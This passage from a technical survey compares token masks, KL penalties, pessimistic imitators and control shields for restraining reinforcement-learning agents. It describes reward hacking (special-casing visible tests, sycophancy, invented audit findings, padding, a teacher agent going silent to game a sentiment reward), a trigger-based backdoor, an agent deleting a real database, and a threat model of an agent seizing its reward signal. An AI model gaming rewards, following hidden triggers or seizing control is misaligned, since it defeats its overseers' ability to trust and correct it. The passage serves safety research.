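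The last method in the table, persona-preserving regularization, trains on the reward under the programmer prompt but applies the KL penalty to responses written with no system prompt. It nearly eliminated hacking while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the policy less likely to sample the hack, so training has fewer chances to reinforce it. A mask might help in the same way if it blocked the most common versions of a hack.

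The differences in accuracy are less certain than the differences in hacking. The accuracy gap between GRPO alone and GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty is about seven of the 150 test problems, and the spreads between runs overlap.

The environment's creators tried recognising hacks by their content instead. When training penalised the hacks flagged by a perfectly accurate monitor, the hack rate stayed near zero, and the model solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. A monitor that read the model's internal activations also kept hacking at zero, although it was only about 80% accurate. Removing flagged responses worked less well than penalising them. A mask is more like removal, because it keeps blocked hacks out of the training samples without teaching the policy to avoid them.

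### Which behaviours spread

Once the policy samples a behaviour regularly, a low starting rate delays its growth only slightly. If each update multiplies the odds of a hack by 1.2, the hack grows from 1.25 in 10,000 responses to half of all responses in about 49 updates. Starting at a tenth of that rate adds only about 13 updates, as long as the policy still samples the hack often enough for training to reinforce it.

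The variety of training tasks also affects which behaviours spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training uses 100 environments equally often. A trick that works in only one can earn reward in 1% of the samples, but a habit of working out what the grader checks can earn reward in every environment.

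*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model, in which reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rarer can still become dominant if training has enough extra diversity. On a log-log plot of starting probability against diversity, the boundary between where this reasoning becomes dominant and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. Each tenfold cut in the starting probability therefore requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor.

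A mask that made such reasoning rarer without blocking it could therefore fail once training became more varied. Blocking it completely would also be hard, because "the tests only cover small inputs" is an ordinary thing for a programmer to write, and honest debugging often begins with the same thought.

### Which hacks a mask should block

A mask should work best against text that no person would write, such as the high-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found by adversarial search. Strange verbal habits are also a good target. Zhao and colleagues mention a chatbot that had been rewarded for creature metaphors under a "nerdy" persona and began to mention goblins in unrelated conversations. The word "goblin" is very unlikely in most answers, at least until it has appeared once.

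Even if a mask blocks one reward hack, the policy may find another. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let Qwen3.5-2B choose its own rewards from 0 to 9 in 60 training runs. Some runs ended in hyphenated word salad, and another produced the line "Here is a complete and well-structured draft and a full Band 10/10." A mask would probably block much of the word salad, but it may allow the self-praise, which is fluent English. Zhong calls this a toy project, but it shows that the same reward can lead to both kinds of hack.

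A sycophantic answer may be only one token long. Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from another person. The reward depended only on whether the model chose the correct letter. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Copying makes sense for a weak model, because a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options. All four letters, including the wrong ones, will probably be fairly likely under a reference model that is bad at arithmetic.

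Code that special-cases tests also uses ordinary text. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the model had to write a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word. Its function returned "heo" for the word "hello" and the letter "l", as the visible test required, and returned all other words unchanged. Starting an `if` statement for that one case is the unusual choice. The text after that is mostly copied from the prompt, so a reference model that reads the prompt should find it likely.

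Made-up findings can be equally fluent. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With their first two reward schemes, it learned to invent alarming findings or to describe conclusions it had not established. They got better results by changing what earned reward, which a mask cannot do. They had a judge compare pairs of investigations and included target models with no hidden behaviours.

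Padding is difficult to block because a long answer can consist entirely of likely tokens. Suppose the reference model ends a response with probability 0.9 after each paragraph. It then continues with probability 0.1, so a threshold of 0.01 always allows another paragraph. Twenty extra paragraphs would have a probability of at most $10^{-20}$ under the reference model, but the policy could write them in every response. Top-p at 0.9 would stop the padding in this case, but it would also force every honest answer to end after its first paragraph.

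The table lists what to expect from an absolute threshold of about 0.01. These are predictions from how the hacks work, not measured results.

| Hack | What makes it unusual | Expected effect of the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings that fool a reward model | Nearly every token | Blocks it |
| Word salad | Many tokens, though repetition can make them likelier | Blocks most of it |
| Strange verbal habits | One word or phrase | Blocks it until the context makes it likely |
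| Replacing the test function | One or more choices, depending on the model | Depends on how the improbability is spread |
| Special-casing visible tests | The decision to treat one input differently | Probably allows it |
| Agreeing with a wrong suggestion | Often nothing | Allows it |
| Self-praise or invented findings | The content is false, but the wording is normal | Mostly allows it |
| Padding | The answer keeps going | Allows it unless stopping is almost certain |

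### Harmful acts in ordinary words

The wording of a harmful act can be just as ordinary. Zhao and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer requests with a single word, ACCEPT or REFUSE. It accepted none of the harmful requests when the prompt told it to refuse them, and 76.1% when the prompt told it to accept everything. If the reference model is given the second prompt, the mask will allow acceptance for most of these requests. A raw base model has had no training in refusal, so a mask based on one might allow acceptance even more often.

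Harmful advice can also be written in fluent prose. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a particular trigger in the system prompt. When the trigger was present, the model gave misaligned answers to about 60% of general questions unrelated to finance. This was supervised training, so it does not show that reinforcement learning would produce the same behaviour. But the training examples were in normal prose, which a mask based on word probabilities is unlikely to block.

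An agent can do serious damage with a routine command when it is mistaken about which system it is working on. Suppose a note in its context wrongly describes a database as a disposable test copy, and the agent deletes the database to start afresh. The agent has then destroyed real data with a command that appears in many tutorials. The reference model has the same note in its context, so it also assigns the deletion a high probability. A threshold high enough to block this deletion would also block the same command on actual test copies.

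Limiting what the agent has permission to change would prevent this damage no matter how likely the command is. Wu and Tang similarly say of their own experiment that removing write access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening in the model's internal representations.

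## Why a predictive model cannot rule out actions in unfamiliar situations

In the examples so far, harmful actions were likely because people often take the same actions for good reasons. A harmful action can also get a high probability because the situation is new and the reference model has little to go on. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that even an ideal predictor would have this problem. Their argument concerns KL budgets, and it has four steps:

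1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor leaves some probability on actions that the people it imitates would never take, because its data do not rule them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn nearly the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful predictor is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

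Cohen and colleagues worry about near-maximal reward because a very capable agent might get it by taking control of its reward signal and stopping anyone from interfering. Their argument doesn't require anyone in the training data to have done anything similar.

### Staying close to an imitation

Designers want the policy to stay close to people they trust, but they only have a model that imitates those people. Pretraining keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{people}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small, and a KL penalty keeps $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{model})$ small. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which for ordinary distances guarantees that two points close to a third are close to each other. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{people})$ can therefore be large even when the other two divergences are small.

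Suppose people never delete a certain database, but the model and the policy each delete it once in 1,000 runs. The divergence from people to model is 0.001 nats, and from policy to model it is zero. The divergence from policy to people is infinite, because the policy sometimes deletes the database and people never do.

Pretraining does little to correct a model that gives too much probability to a wrong token in a rare context. If the model gives probability 0.02 to a token that people never write in some context, its loss there is only about 0.02 nats too high. If that context makes up a millionth of the data, the average loss rises by 0.00000002 nats. But a mask that allows every token with probability above 0.01 would allow this one.

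### Prediction with many hypotheses

The ideal predictor in the argument is a Bayesian mixture. It starts with many hypotheses about how the demonstrators (the people it imitates) choose their actions. Each hypothesis $\nu$ gives every possible next action $a$ a probability after a history $h$, and the mixture averages them:

$$\xi(a\mid h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,\nu(a\mid h)$$

The weight $w(\nu\mid h)$ of a hypothesis $\nu$ is proportional to its starting weight times the probability it assigned to the demonstrators' actions so far. Hypotheses that predicted those actions badly therefore lose weight to those that predicted them well.

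Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, in which the hypotheses are computer programs and a program of $\ell$ bits has a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$. A program that is 10 bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. If both have made identical predictions so far, that ratio has not changed, however much data the mixture has processed.

### Hypotheses that switch

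For any hypothesis $\nu$, there is another that behaves exactly like $\nu$ until some event $E$ happens and then does whatever earns a high reward. As long as $E$ has never happened, no data can distinguish the two. The switching version needs some extra code, whose length in bits is

$$\Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(u)+d$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the reward function, and $d$ covers the code for searching through policies. The number $u$ specifies how good a policy must be for the search to stop.

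Every hypothesis has a switching version, so together the switching versions always hold more than $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight when $E$ first happens. If $\pi^*$ is the policy they switch to, the mixture gives any later sequence of actions more than $2^{-\Delta}$ times its probability under $\pi^*$. It follows that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)<\Delta\ln 2\ \text{nats}$$

The core of the paper's Theorem 1 is that, after an unprecedented event, some policy can get arbitrarily close to the best achievable reward, as predicted by the mixture, while staying within this KL divergence. If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the limit would be about 14 nats for the agent's whole remaining lifetime, however many actions it took.

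The bound has no term for the demonstrators' conduct. Cohen and colleagues also stress that it does not depend directly on the amount of training data, although the data do affect two of its terms. More experience leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, so $K(E)$ rises, but they prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof relies on time steps whose numbers are very easy to describe, such as step one trillion. Reaching such a step is unprecedented, and there is always another one ahead.

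The other term is $K(u)$, where $u$ is the target reward multiplied by the probability of the entire history. This makes $u$ extremely small, but a program only has to specify it roughly. For a history containing $10^{13}$ bits of information, specifying the order of magnitude of $u$ takes around 50 bits, or about 35 nats, unless some pattern allows a shorter description. That is not negligible, but doubling the history adds only about one bit.

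An agent with a fixed KL budget can also imitate the reference model until the first suitable event. KL divergence adds up over time, but imitation adds none, so the agent still has its whole budget when the event occurs.

Switching to another measure of distance does not obviously help. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event. Under a limit on that distance, the best policy raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people. A finite KL divergence at least guarantees that anything impossible under the reference stays impossible, which a limit on total variation distance does not.

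### What the theorem implies for a mask

Suppose $\pi^*$ always takes the same actions in a given situation. The probabilities of its tokens under the reference model then multiply to more than $2^{-\Delta}$. If $\Delta=20$, this bound is about one in a million, so at most three of those tokens can have a probability below 0.01. Four would bring the product below one in a hundred million. A mask with a threshold of 0.01 would therefore block at most three tokens, however long $\pi^*$ acts.

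Blocking one token may still be enough to prevent the abnormal behaviour. Suppose every ordinary hypothesis gives the agent's first abnormal token a probability of zero. The mixture then gives that token a probability of only about one in a million, which is the weight of the switching hypotheses, so the mask blocks it. Without the mask, writing the token would refute all the ordinary hypotheses, and the mixture would then predict the rest of the abnormal behaviour with near certainty.

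The policy may be able to switch gradually instead, much as a few clues in the context made sabotage likely in the earlier example. For example, it could output six tokens that each have a probability of 0.1 under the ordinary hypotheses and nearly 1 under the switching ones. Together, these tokens raise the odds of the switching hypotheses from one in a million to about even. The mask allows all six, and it then also allows the abnormal token.

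A mask and a KL budget therefore fail on different switches. A budget of 10 nats allows a single token with a probability of 1 in 22,000, which a mask with a threshold of 0.01 blocks. The mask allows the gradual switch, which uses about 14 nats, more than the budget allows. Using the mask and the budget together would block both switches.

### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available base model. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation with a trained agent, which played the teacher. Mixtral was also the reference model for the teacher. After each of the student's replies, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, higher for more positive replies. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

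They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and a penalty strong enough to restrain it prevented the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy network that takes a total KL budget for the episode as an input and cannot exceed it. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had not learned to earn much reward.

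With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages, and the student sent empty replies. The classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which is less than a cheerful reply would get, but blank lines use so few tokens that many more replies fit into an episode. If a cheerful exchange takes 40 tokens and a blank one takes 8, an episode can hold six cheerful exchanges, which score at most 6 points in total, or 32 blank ones, which score 16. The agents with 20 nats also switched from double to single line spacing, which let them fit in still more replies. The agents with 10 nats could not change the spacing within their limit, and their exchanges were empty only some of the time.

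GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named teacher won, with margins of error of about two to five percentage points.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Once the conversation has gone quiet, further silence adds almost no divergence, so a longer episode contains more of it. A low KL divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a long-running agent is behaving normally.

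Whether a mask would have prevented the silence depends on how the divergence from the base model was spread across tokens. Most of it occurred over the agents' first few replies, with a further, nearly one-time divergence when the spacing changed. This looks more like a gradual switch than a single very improbable token. The network's design may have encouraged this pattern, because at the start of training it used a sixteenth of the remaining divergence budget on each token, or 1.25 nats when 20 remained.

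Any step that diverges from the reference model by more than 4.6 nats must involve a token with a reference probability below 0.01, so a mask with that threshold would have interfered with it. If the agent always chose the same tokens and a divergence of 20 nats were spread evenly over four of them, each would have a reference probability of 0.007 and the mask would block them all. If it were spread evenly over ten, each would have a probability of 0.14 and the mask would allow them all. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compares base models token by token with versions trained to reason. The same comparison on models that had learned a reward hack would help to choose a threshold.

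### How far the argument applies to real models

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no real model performs it. Cohen and colleagues answer that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so if it fails, we should be wary of increasingly careful predictors. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's view that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

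Solomonoff induction takes account of a program's length but not its running time. The switching hypotheses need little code to search through possible policies, but the search could take longer than the age of the universe. A language model cannot contain a working version of that search, so the theorem's bound does not apply to it. However, reinforcement learning finds the high-reward policy, so the reference model only has to give the resulting actions enough probability.

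The experiment supports the claim that training can steer an agent into simple behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the base model. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not test whether high-reward policies are simple in general. The best policy in this experiment, silence, is simple for reasons unrelated to its being the best.

The fairly high probability that Mixtral gave to silence may also have been accurate. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." They may be right about conversations, but a base model is trained on all kinds of text, including worksheets and templates with blank lines after each speaker's name. After two or three blank lines, more blank lines may be a good prediction. In that case, part of the problem was that the training data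 included much besides the conduct of trusted teachers, as does the training data of any base model used for a mask.

The harm was also mild. A teacher who ignores a student is unhelpful, but far less harmful than an agent that seizes control of its reward. Cohen and colleagues say current systems are too weak to show the failure the theorem describes. The experiment is better read as a demonstration of the mechanism than as a measure of the danger.

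In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter compares the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier misclassifies them. In both cases, an optimiser searches among inputs close to something normal for the one that most exploits a flawed function. The commenter suggests checking whether text looks normal at several scales, from single tokens up to a summary of the whole. A token mask checks only the smallest scale, and the silent teacher would probably look much stranger in a summary than it does token by token.

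### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model. They take the design from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal M_\alpha(h)}\nu(a\mid h)$$

To form the set $\mathcal M_\alpha(h)$ of plausible hypotheses, the imitator ranks all hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. With a smaller $\alpha$, the imitator keeps more hypotheses and is more cautious.

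Suppose a coding agent that imitates a human demonstrator finds an unfamiliar lock on a database. Three hypotheses about the demonstrator remain, and with $\alpha=0.1$ the agent keeps all three. These numbers are invented.

| | Weight | Wait | Restart the job | Delete the lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
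| Bayesian mixture | | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The mixture gives deletion a probability of 0.08, so a mask with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero, because under two plausible hypotheses the demonstrator would never do it. The imitator's probabilities add up to 0.6, and with the remaining probability of 0.4, it lets the demonstrator decide.

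The guarantee requires the true description of the demonstrator, $\mu$, to be among the hypotheses. If $\alpha<\delta\,w(\mu)$, where $w(\mu)$ is the starting weight of $\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\mu$ stays in the plausible set forever. While it does, the minimum over the set satisfies $\nu_\alpha(a\mid h)\le\mu(a\mid h)$ for every action, so any policy within $b$ nats of the pessimistic imitator is also within $b$ nats of the demonstrator. A policy with a finite divergence from the imitator therefore cannot take an action that the demonstrator would never take.

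A mask with an absolute threshold has a similar guarantee, since any action above the threshold under $\nu_\alpha$ must also be above it under $\mu$. The other masks do not, because top-k always allows $k$ actions, however low their probabilities, and min-p lowers its cut-off when disagreement makes all the imitator's probabilities small.

The condition on $\alpha$ is strict. If the shortest description of the demonstrator were 1,000 bits long, a 99% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ below about $10^{-303}$, and describing a person would surely take far more bits. Designers would also have to estimate that length, because they do not know the true description.

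### Asking for help

An absolute threshold on a pessimistic imitator may block every action. The usual fallback, allowing the most likely action, would then make the agent act exactly when the plausible hypotheses disagree most. Cohen and colleagues would instead let the agent decline to choose, and ideally a human demonstrator would then take over. To encourage the agent to act whenever the constraint permits, designers can give zero reward to any run that ends without a choice.

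Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer. The expected sum of the cubes of the request probabilities over infinite time is finite, so the probability cannot stay above any fixed positive level. The total number of requests can still be large. For example, a request probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the theorem but produce about 6,600 requests on average in the first million steps.

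Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also ran a small simulation in which an imitator helps a travel agent choose restaurants for three fussy clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and a client quits if the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million hypotheses. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those. The hypotheses included the true demonstrator, which nobody can ensure when the demonstrator is a real person.

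### Approximations and the limit on capability

Nobody can compute the exact version for a realistic set of hypotheses, and Cohen and colleagues describe finding a practical approximation as an open problem. One option is to train several language models and allow a token only if all of them rate it above the threshold. But models trained on similar data may all make the same wrong guess in a new situation, and then requiring them all to agree rules out nothing. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse an ensemble where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant hypothesis.

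Later research has made related forms of caution practical. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen et al., 2025) used an ensemble of neural networks to represent uncertainty about the reward, then computed a policy that is robust to that uncertainty. The policies acted cautiously in every test task without safety tuning for each one. But because this method addresses uncertainty about what the designers want rather than what a demonstrator might do, it does not supply the bound that the pessimistic imitator needs. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) uses a Bayesian posterior to derive limits on the probability of harm. These limits hold only with some probability, and requiring more certainty generally makes them looser.

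Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would limit what an agent can achieve. Cohen and colleagues say they have a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the very best performance. The agent can still improve on people somewhat, because a KL budget lets its policy frequently do things that people do only rarely.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents an earlier design with a similar gap between what is proved and what is hoped for. Its agent pursues reward under pessimistic assumptions and asks a mentor for help less and less often. The paper proves that the agent's performance approaches at least the mentor's level, but offers only informal arguments that it would do significantly better.

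In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another replies that if designers can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, they can probably extrapolate from normal behaviour too. The first commenter thinks rewards extrapolate further than normal behaviour, because people can recognise a cure for malaria and reward it even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it.

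## Shields and action masks in control and robotics

Engineers who train robots and control systems often restrict a learning agent's actions, usually based on what those actions can lead to. A shield blocks or replaces actions that, according to a model of the environment, could lead to a violation of a stated safety rule. Unlike a reference-model mask, a shield needs a written rule and a model of the environment. If both are correct, it can guarantee that the agent never breaks the rule.

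### How to build a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction using a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres, and an agent opens and closes its inlet valve. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, whether the valve is open or closed. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent has to learn to keep energy use low.

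The first step is to write the safety rule in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. $G$ means "at every step" and $X$ means "at the next step". The tank must never run dry or overflow:

$$G(\text{level}>0)\land G(\text{level}<100)$$

To limit wear, the valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds. For closing, the rule is

$$G\big((\text{open}\land X\,\text{close})\to XX\,\text{close}\land XXX\,\text{close}\big)$$

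and a matching rule covers opening.

The second step is to build an abstract model of the environment. It covers only what the rule mentions, here the level, the valve and the ranges of flow, and leaves out the heater. The model has to be conservative, meaning that anything that can happen in the real tank can also happen in the model.

The shield's designer then treats the problem as a game. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that could follow action $a$ in state $s$. The designer needs the largest set $W$ of rule-abiding states in which the agent can always stay:

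$$\text{for every } s\in W \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W$$

To find $W$, a program starts with the set of states that obey the rule. It removes each state from which every action risks leaving the set, and repeats this until no such state remains. The game for the water tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

The shield then allows the actions

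$$A(s)=\{a:\mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W\}$$

An agent that starts in $W$ always has at least one allowed action, so a shield doesn't need the fallback that an absolute probability threshold needs. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

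### Closing the valve too early

Suppose the valve has been open for a while and the tank holds 3 litres. Closing the valve is risky, even though the level can fall by at most 1 litre in the next second, because the valve then has to stay shut for three seconds. The table gives the lowest possible level after each second.

| Seconds after closing | Starting at 4 litres | Starting at 3 litres |
|---|---|---|
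| 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent closes the valve at 3 litres, it may have no safe action left one second later. The tank could then hold 2 litres, which is still an allowed level, but opening the valve would break the wear rule and leaving it shut could empty the tank. This state is therefore outside $W$, so the shield blocks closing at 3 litres. It allows closing at 4 litres because at least 1 litre remains when the valve can open again, and from then on the inflow at least matches the outflow.

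The same reasoning applies at the top of the tank. Three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres, so the shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The shield blocks closing at 3 litres because the worst case is possible under the model. Closing might still have turned out fine, since the level doesn't fall if nobody draws any water.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the water tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari submarine game Seaquest. The shielded agents did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test and usually learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented rule violations without changing the agent's performance. The rules in these tests were simple, and the researchers could describe the relevant part of each environment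 accurately. The researchers keep the shield on after training because the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions.

### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 studies with hard safety guarantees and sorts them by how they handle unsafe actions. All the methods use a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which is 1 if a verification procedure has proved action $a$ safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise.

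- Masking lets the agent choose only from verified actions. For discrete actions, the formula is the same as for a token mask, with the verified actions as the allowed set.
- Replacement lets the agent choose freely, then swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or for the action of a backup controller.
- Projection swaps an unsafe action for the nearest safe one, $\arg\min_{a'}\mathrm{dist}(a,a')$ subject to $\varphi(s,a')=1$.

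Masking suits language models best. Replacing a forbidden token with a random allowed one would often produce odd text, and projection requires a measure of distance between tokens, for which there is no obvious choice.

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on balancing a pendulum and on stabilising a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used the same set of safe states for every method and trained with five reinforcement learning algorithms, each with ten random seeds. All the protected agents stayed safe. The table gives results for the drone with three of the algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better.

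| Algorithm | Unprotected: violation rate | Unprotected: reward | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 0.94 | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | 0.95 | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Replacement did best on average over all five algorithms, although the ranking varied between algorithms. We can't infer much about language models from the weak results for masking with continuous PPO, because Krasowski and colleagues had to devise a simple form of continuous masking that works only for box-shaped sets of actions. With discrete PPO, the gap between replacement and masking was smaller than the variation within each method. Unprotected discrete PPO was safe when tested, but nothing ensured its safety during training.

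Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the safety function corrected an action usually helped. With discrete PPO and projection, the penalty cut the share of corrected steps from 46% to 2% and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. Designers of a token mask could similarly penalise the probability that the policy assigns to blocked tokens.

Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe set, which often leaves fewer safe actions at the next step. After a few corrections in a row, the agent can have very little choice. The other methods mostly avoided this problem.

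### Continuous motion and uncertain sensors

For a machine that moves continuously, a control barrier function can play the role of $W$. Engineers choose a function $h(s)$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If the machine moves according to $\dot s=m(s)+b(s)a$, its action must satisfy

$$\nabla h(s)\cdot\big(m(s)+b(s)\,a\big)\ge-\alpha(h(s))$$

The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so the machine must approach the edge more and more slowly. Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall, $h$ is its distance in metres, and $\alpha(h)=0.5h$. It may drive at up to 5 metres a second when it is 10 metres away, but only 1 metre a second when it is 2 metres away. Control barrier functions usually work by projection, and a computer can find the nearest permitted action efficiently for systems of this form.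 Krasowski and colleagues warn that a suitable $h$ is hard to find, especially with moving obstacles.

Other shields work with probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely a system is to reach a forbidden state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) deals with noisy sensors by reweighting actions instead of simply allowing or rejecting them:

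$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)}{\sum_b\pi(b\mid s)\,P(\text{safe}\mid s,b)}$$

Suppose a driving policy accelerates with probability 0.9 and brakes with probability 0.1, and sensor data indicate a 30% chance that someone is in the road. If accelerating is therefore safe with probability 0.7 and braking is always safe, the formula raises the probability of braking only to about 0.14. Reweighting makes the policy safer, but by itself it doesn't prevent a dangerous action to which the original policy gives a high probability.

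Like the correction for grammar masks that Park and colleagues derived, this formula looks ahead, which an ordinary token mask does not do.

### Consequences and familiarity

A reference-model mask reflects an action's consequences only indirectly, through the behaviour of the people whose text or actions the model learned from. This can be useful because people plan ahead. If experienced operators never close the valve at 3 litres, a model trained on their records will probably give that action a low probability.

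But the operators may have relied on information that the model doesn't receive. Suppose they close the valve at 3 litres 10% of the time, but only when a gauge shows that nobody is drawing water. The tank has never run dry, and their log leaves out the gauge readings. A reference model trained on the log gives closing at 3 litres a probability of 0.1, so a mask with a threshold of 0.05 allows it. If low water levels save energy, the policy may learn to close the valve at 3 litres every time, even when someone is drawing water.

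At the next step, the reference model gives a probability near 1 to leaving the valve shut, because the operators always kept it shut for three seconds. The mask therefore blocks opening the valve. Opening it would break the wear rule but keep the tank from running dry. If someone is drawing 1 litre a second, every action the mask allows leads to an empty tank.

A mask's allowed set depends only on $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)$, so an action can pass even if every allowed continuation is bad. A shield rules out such actions because its allowed set depends on $W$, which excludes states with no safe way to continue.

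A mask can also block safe actions. If operators rarely open the valve when the tank holds 50 litres, a familiarity mask may block opening it at that level, even though the level is far from both limits. The shield allows it as long as the valve has kept its last setting for three seconds.

| | Shield | Reference-model mask |
|---|---|---|
| Allows an action if | Every outcome in the model leaves a safe way to continue | The reference model gives it enough probability |
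| Designers must supply | A rule that covers the harm and a conservative model of the environment | A reference model and a threshold |
| Further conditions for a safety guarantee | The agent starts in $W$, observes the state accurately and always acts through the shield | Every harmful course of action includes a step below the threshold, in every context the policy can reach, and the mask stays on |
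| Main ways to fail | Harm that the rule omits, or events that the model omits | Harm made of familiar steps, or context that the reference model lacks |

The mask's guarantee requires a strict version of the safety case's first premise. The earlier examples of hacks built from common tokens suggest that this condition is false for language models. The shield's conditions are also demanding. The guarantee for Alshiekh and colleagues' shield no longer holds once the environment does something that the model of the environment rules out, such as a leak that drains 2 litres a second.

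### Masking whole moves in chess

Shields for robots usually act on whole actions, such as closing a valve, whereas a language model may have hundreds of ways to write the same action. This problem doesn't arise in chess, because every position has a finite list of legal moves and each move has a standard notation, such as "e2e4".

*VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Verbalized Action Masking on two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and a program checks the model's answer. A move not on the list incurs a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. The model can still write a forbidden move, so the mask is a soft constraint unless the penalty is unlimited.

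This mask is for exploration. The model first suggests a group of moves. If the group doesn't include the move that the chess engine Stockfish rates best, the training program removes the suggested moves from the list and prompts the model again. It repeats this until the model suggests the best move or runs out of rounds.

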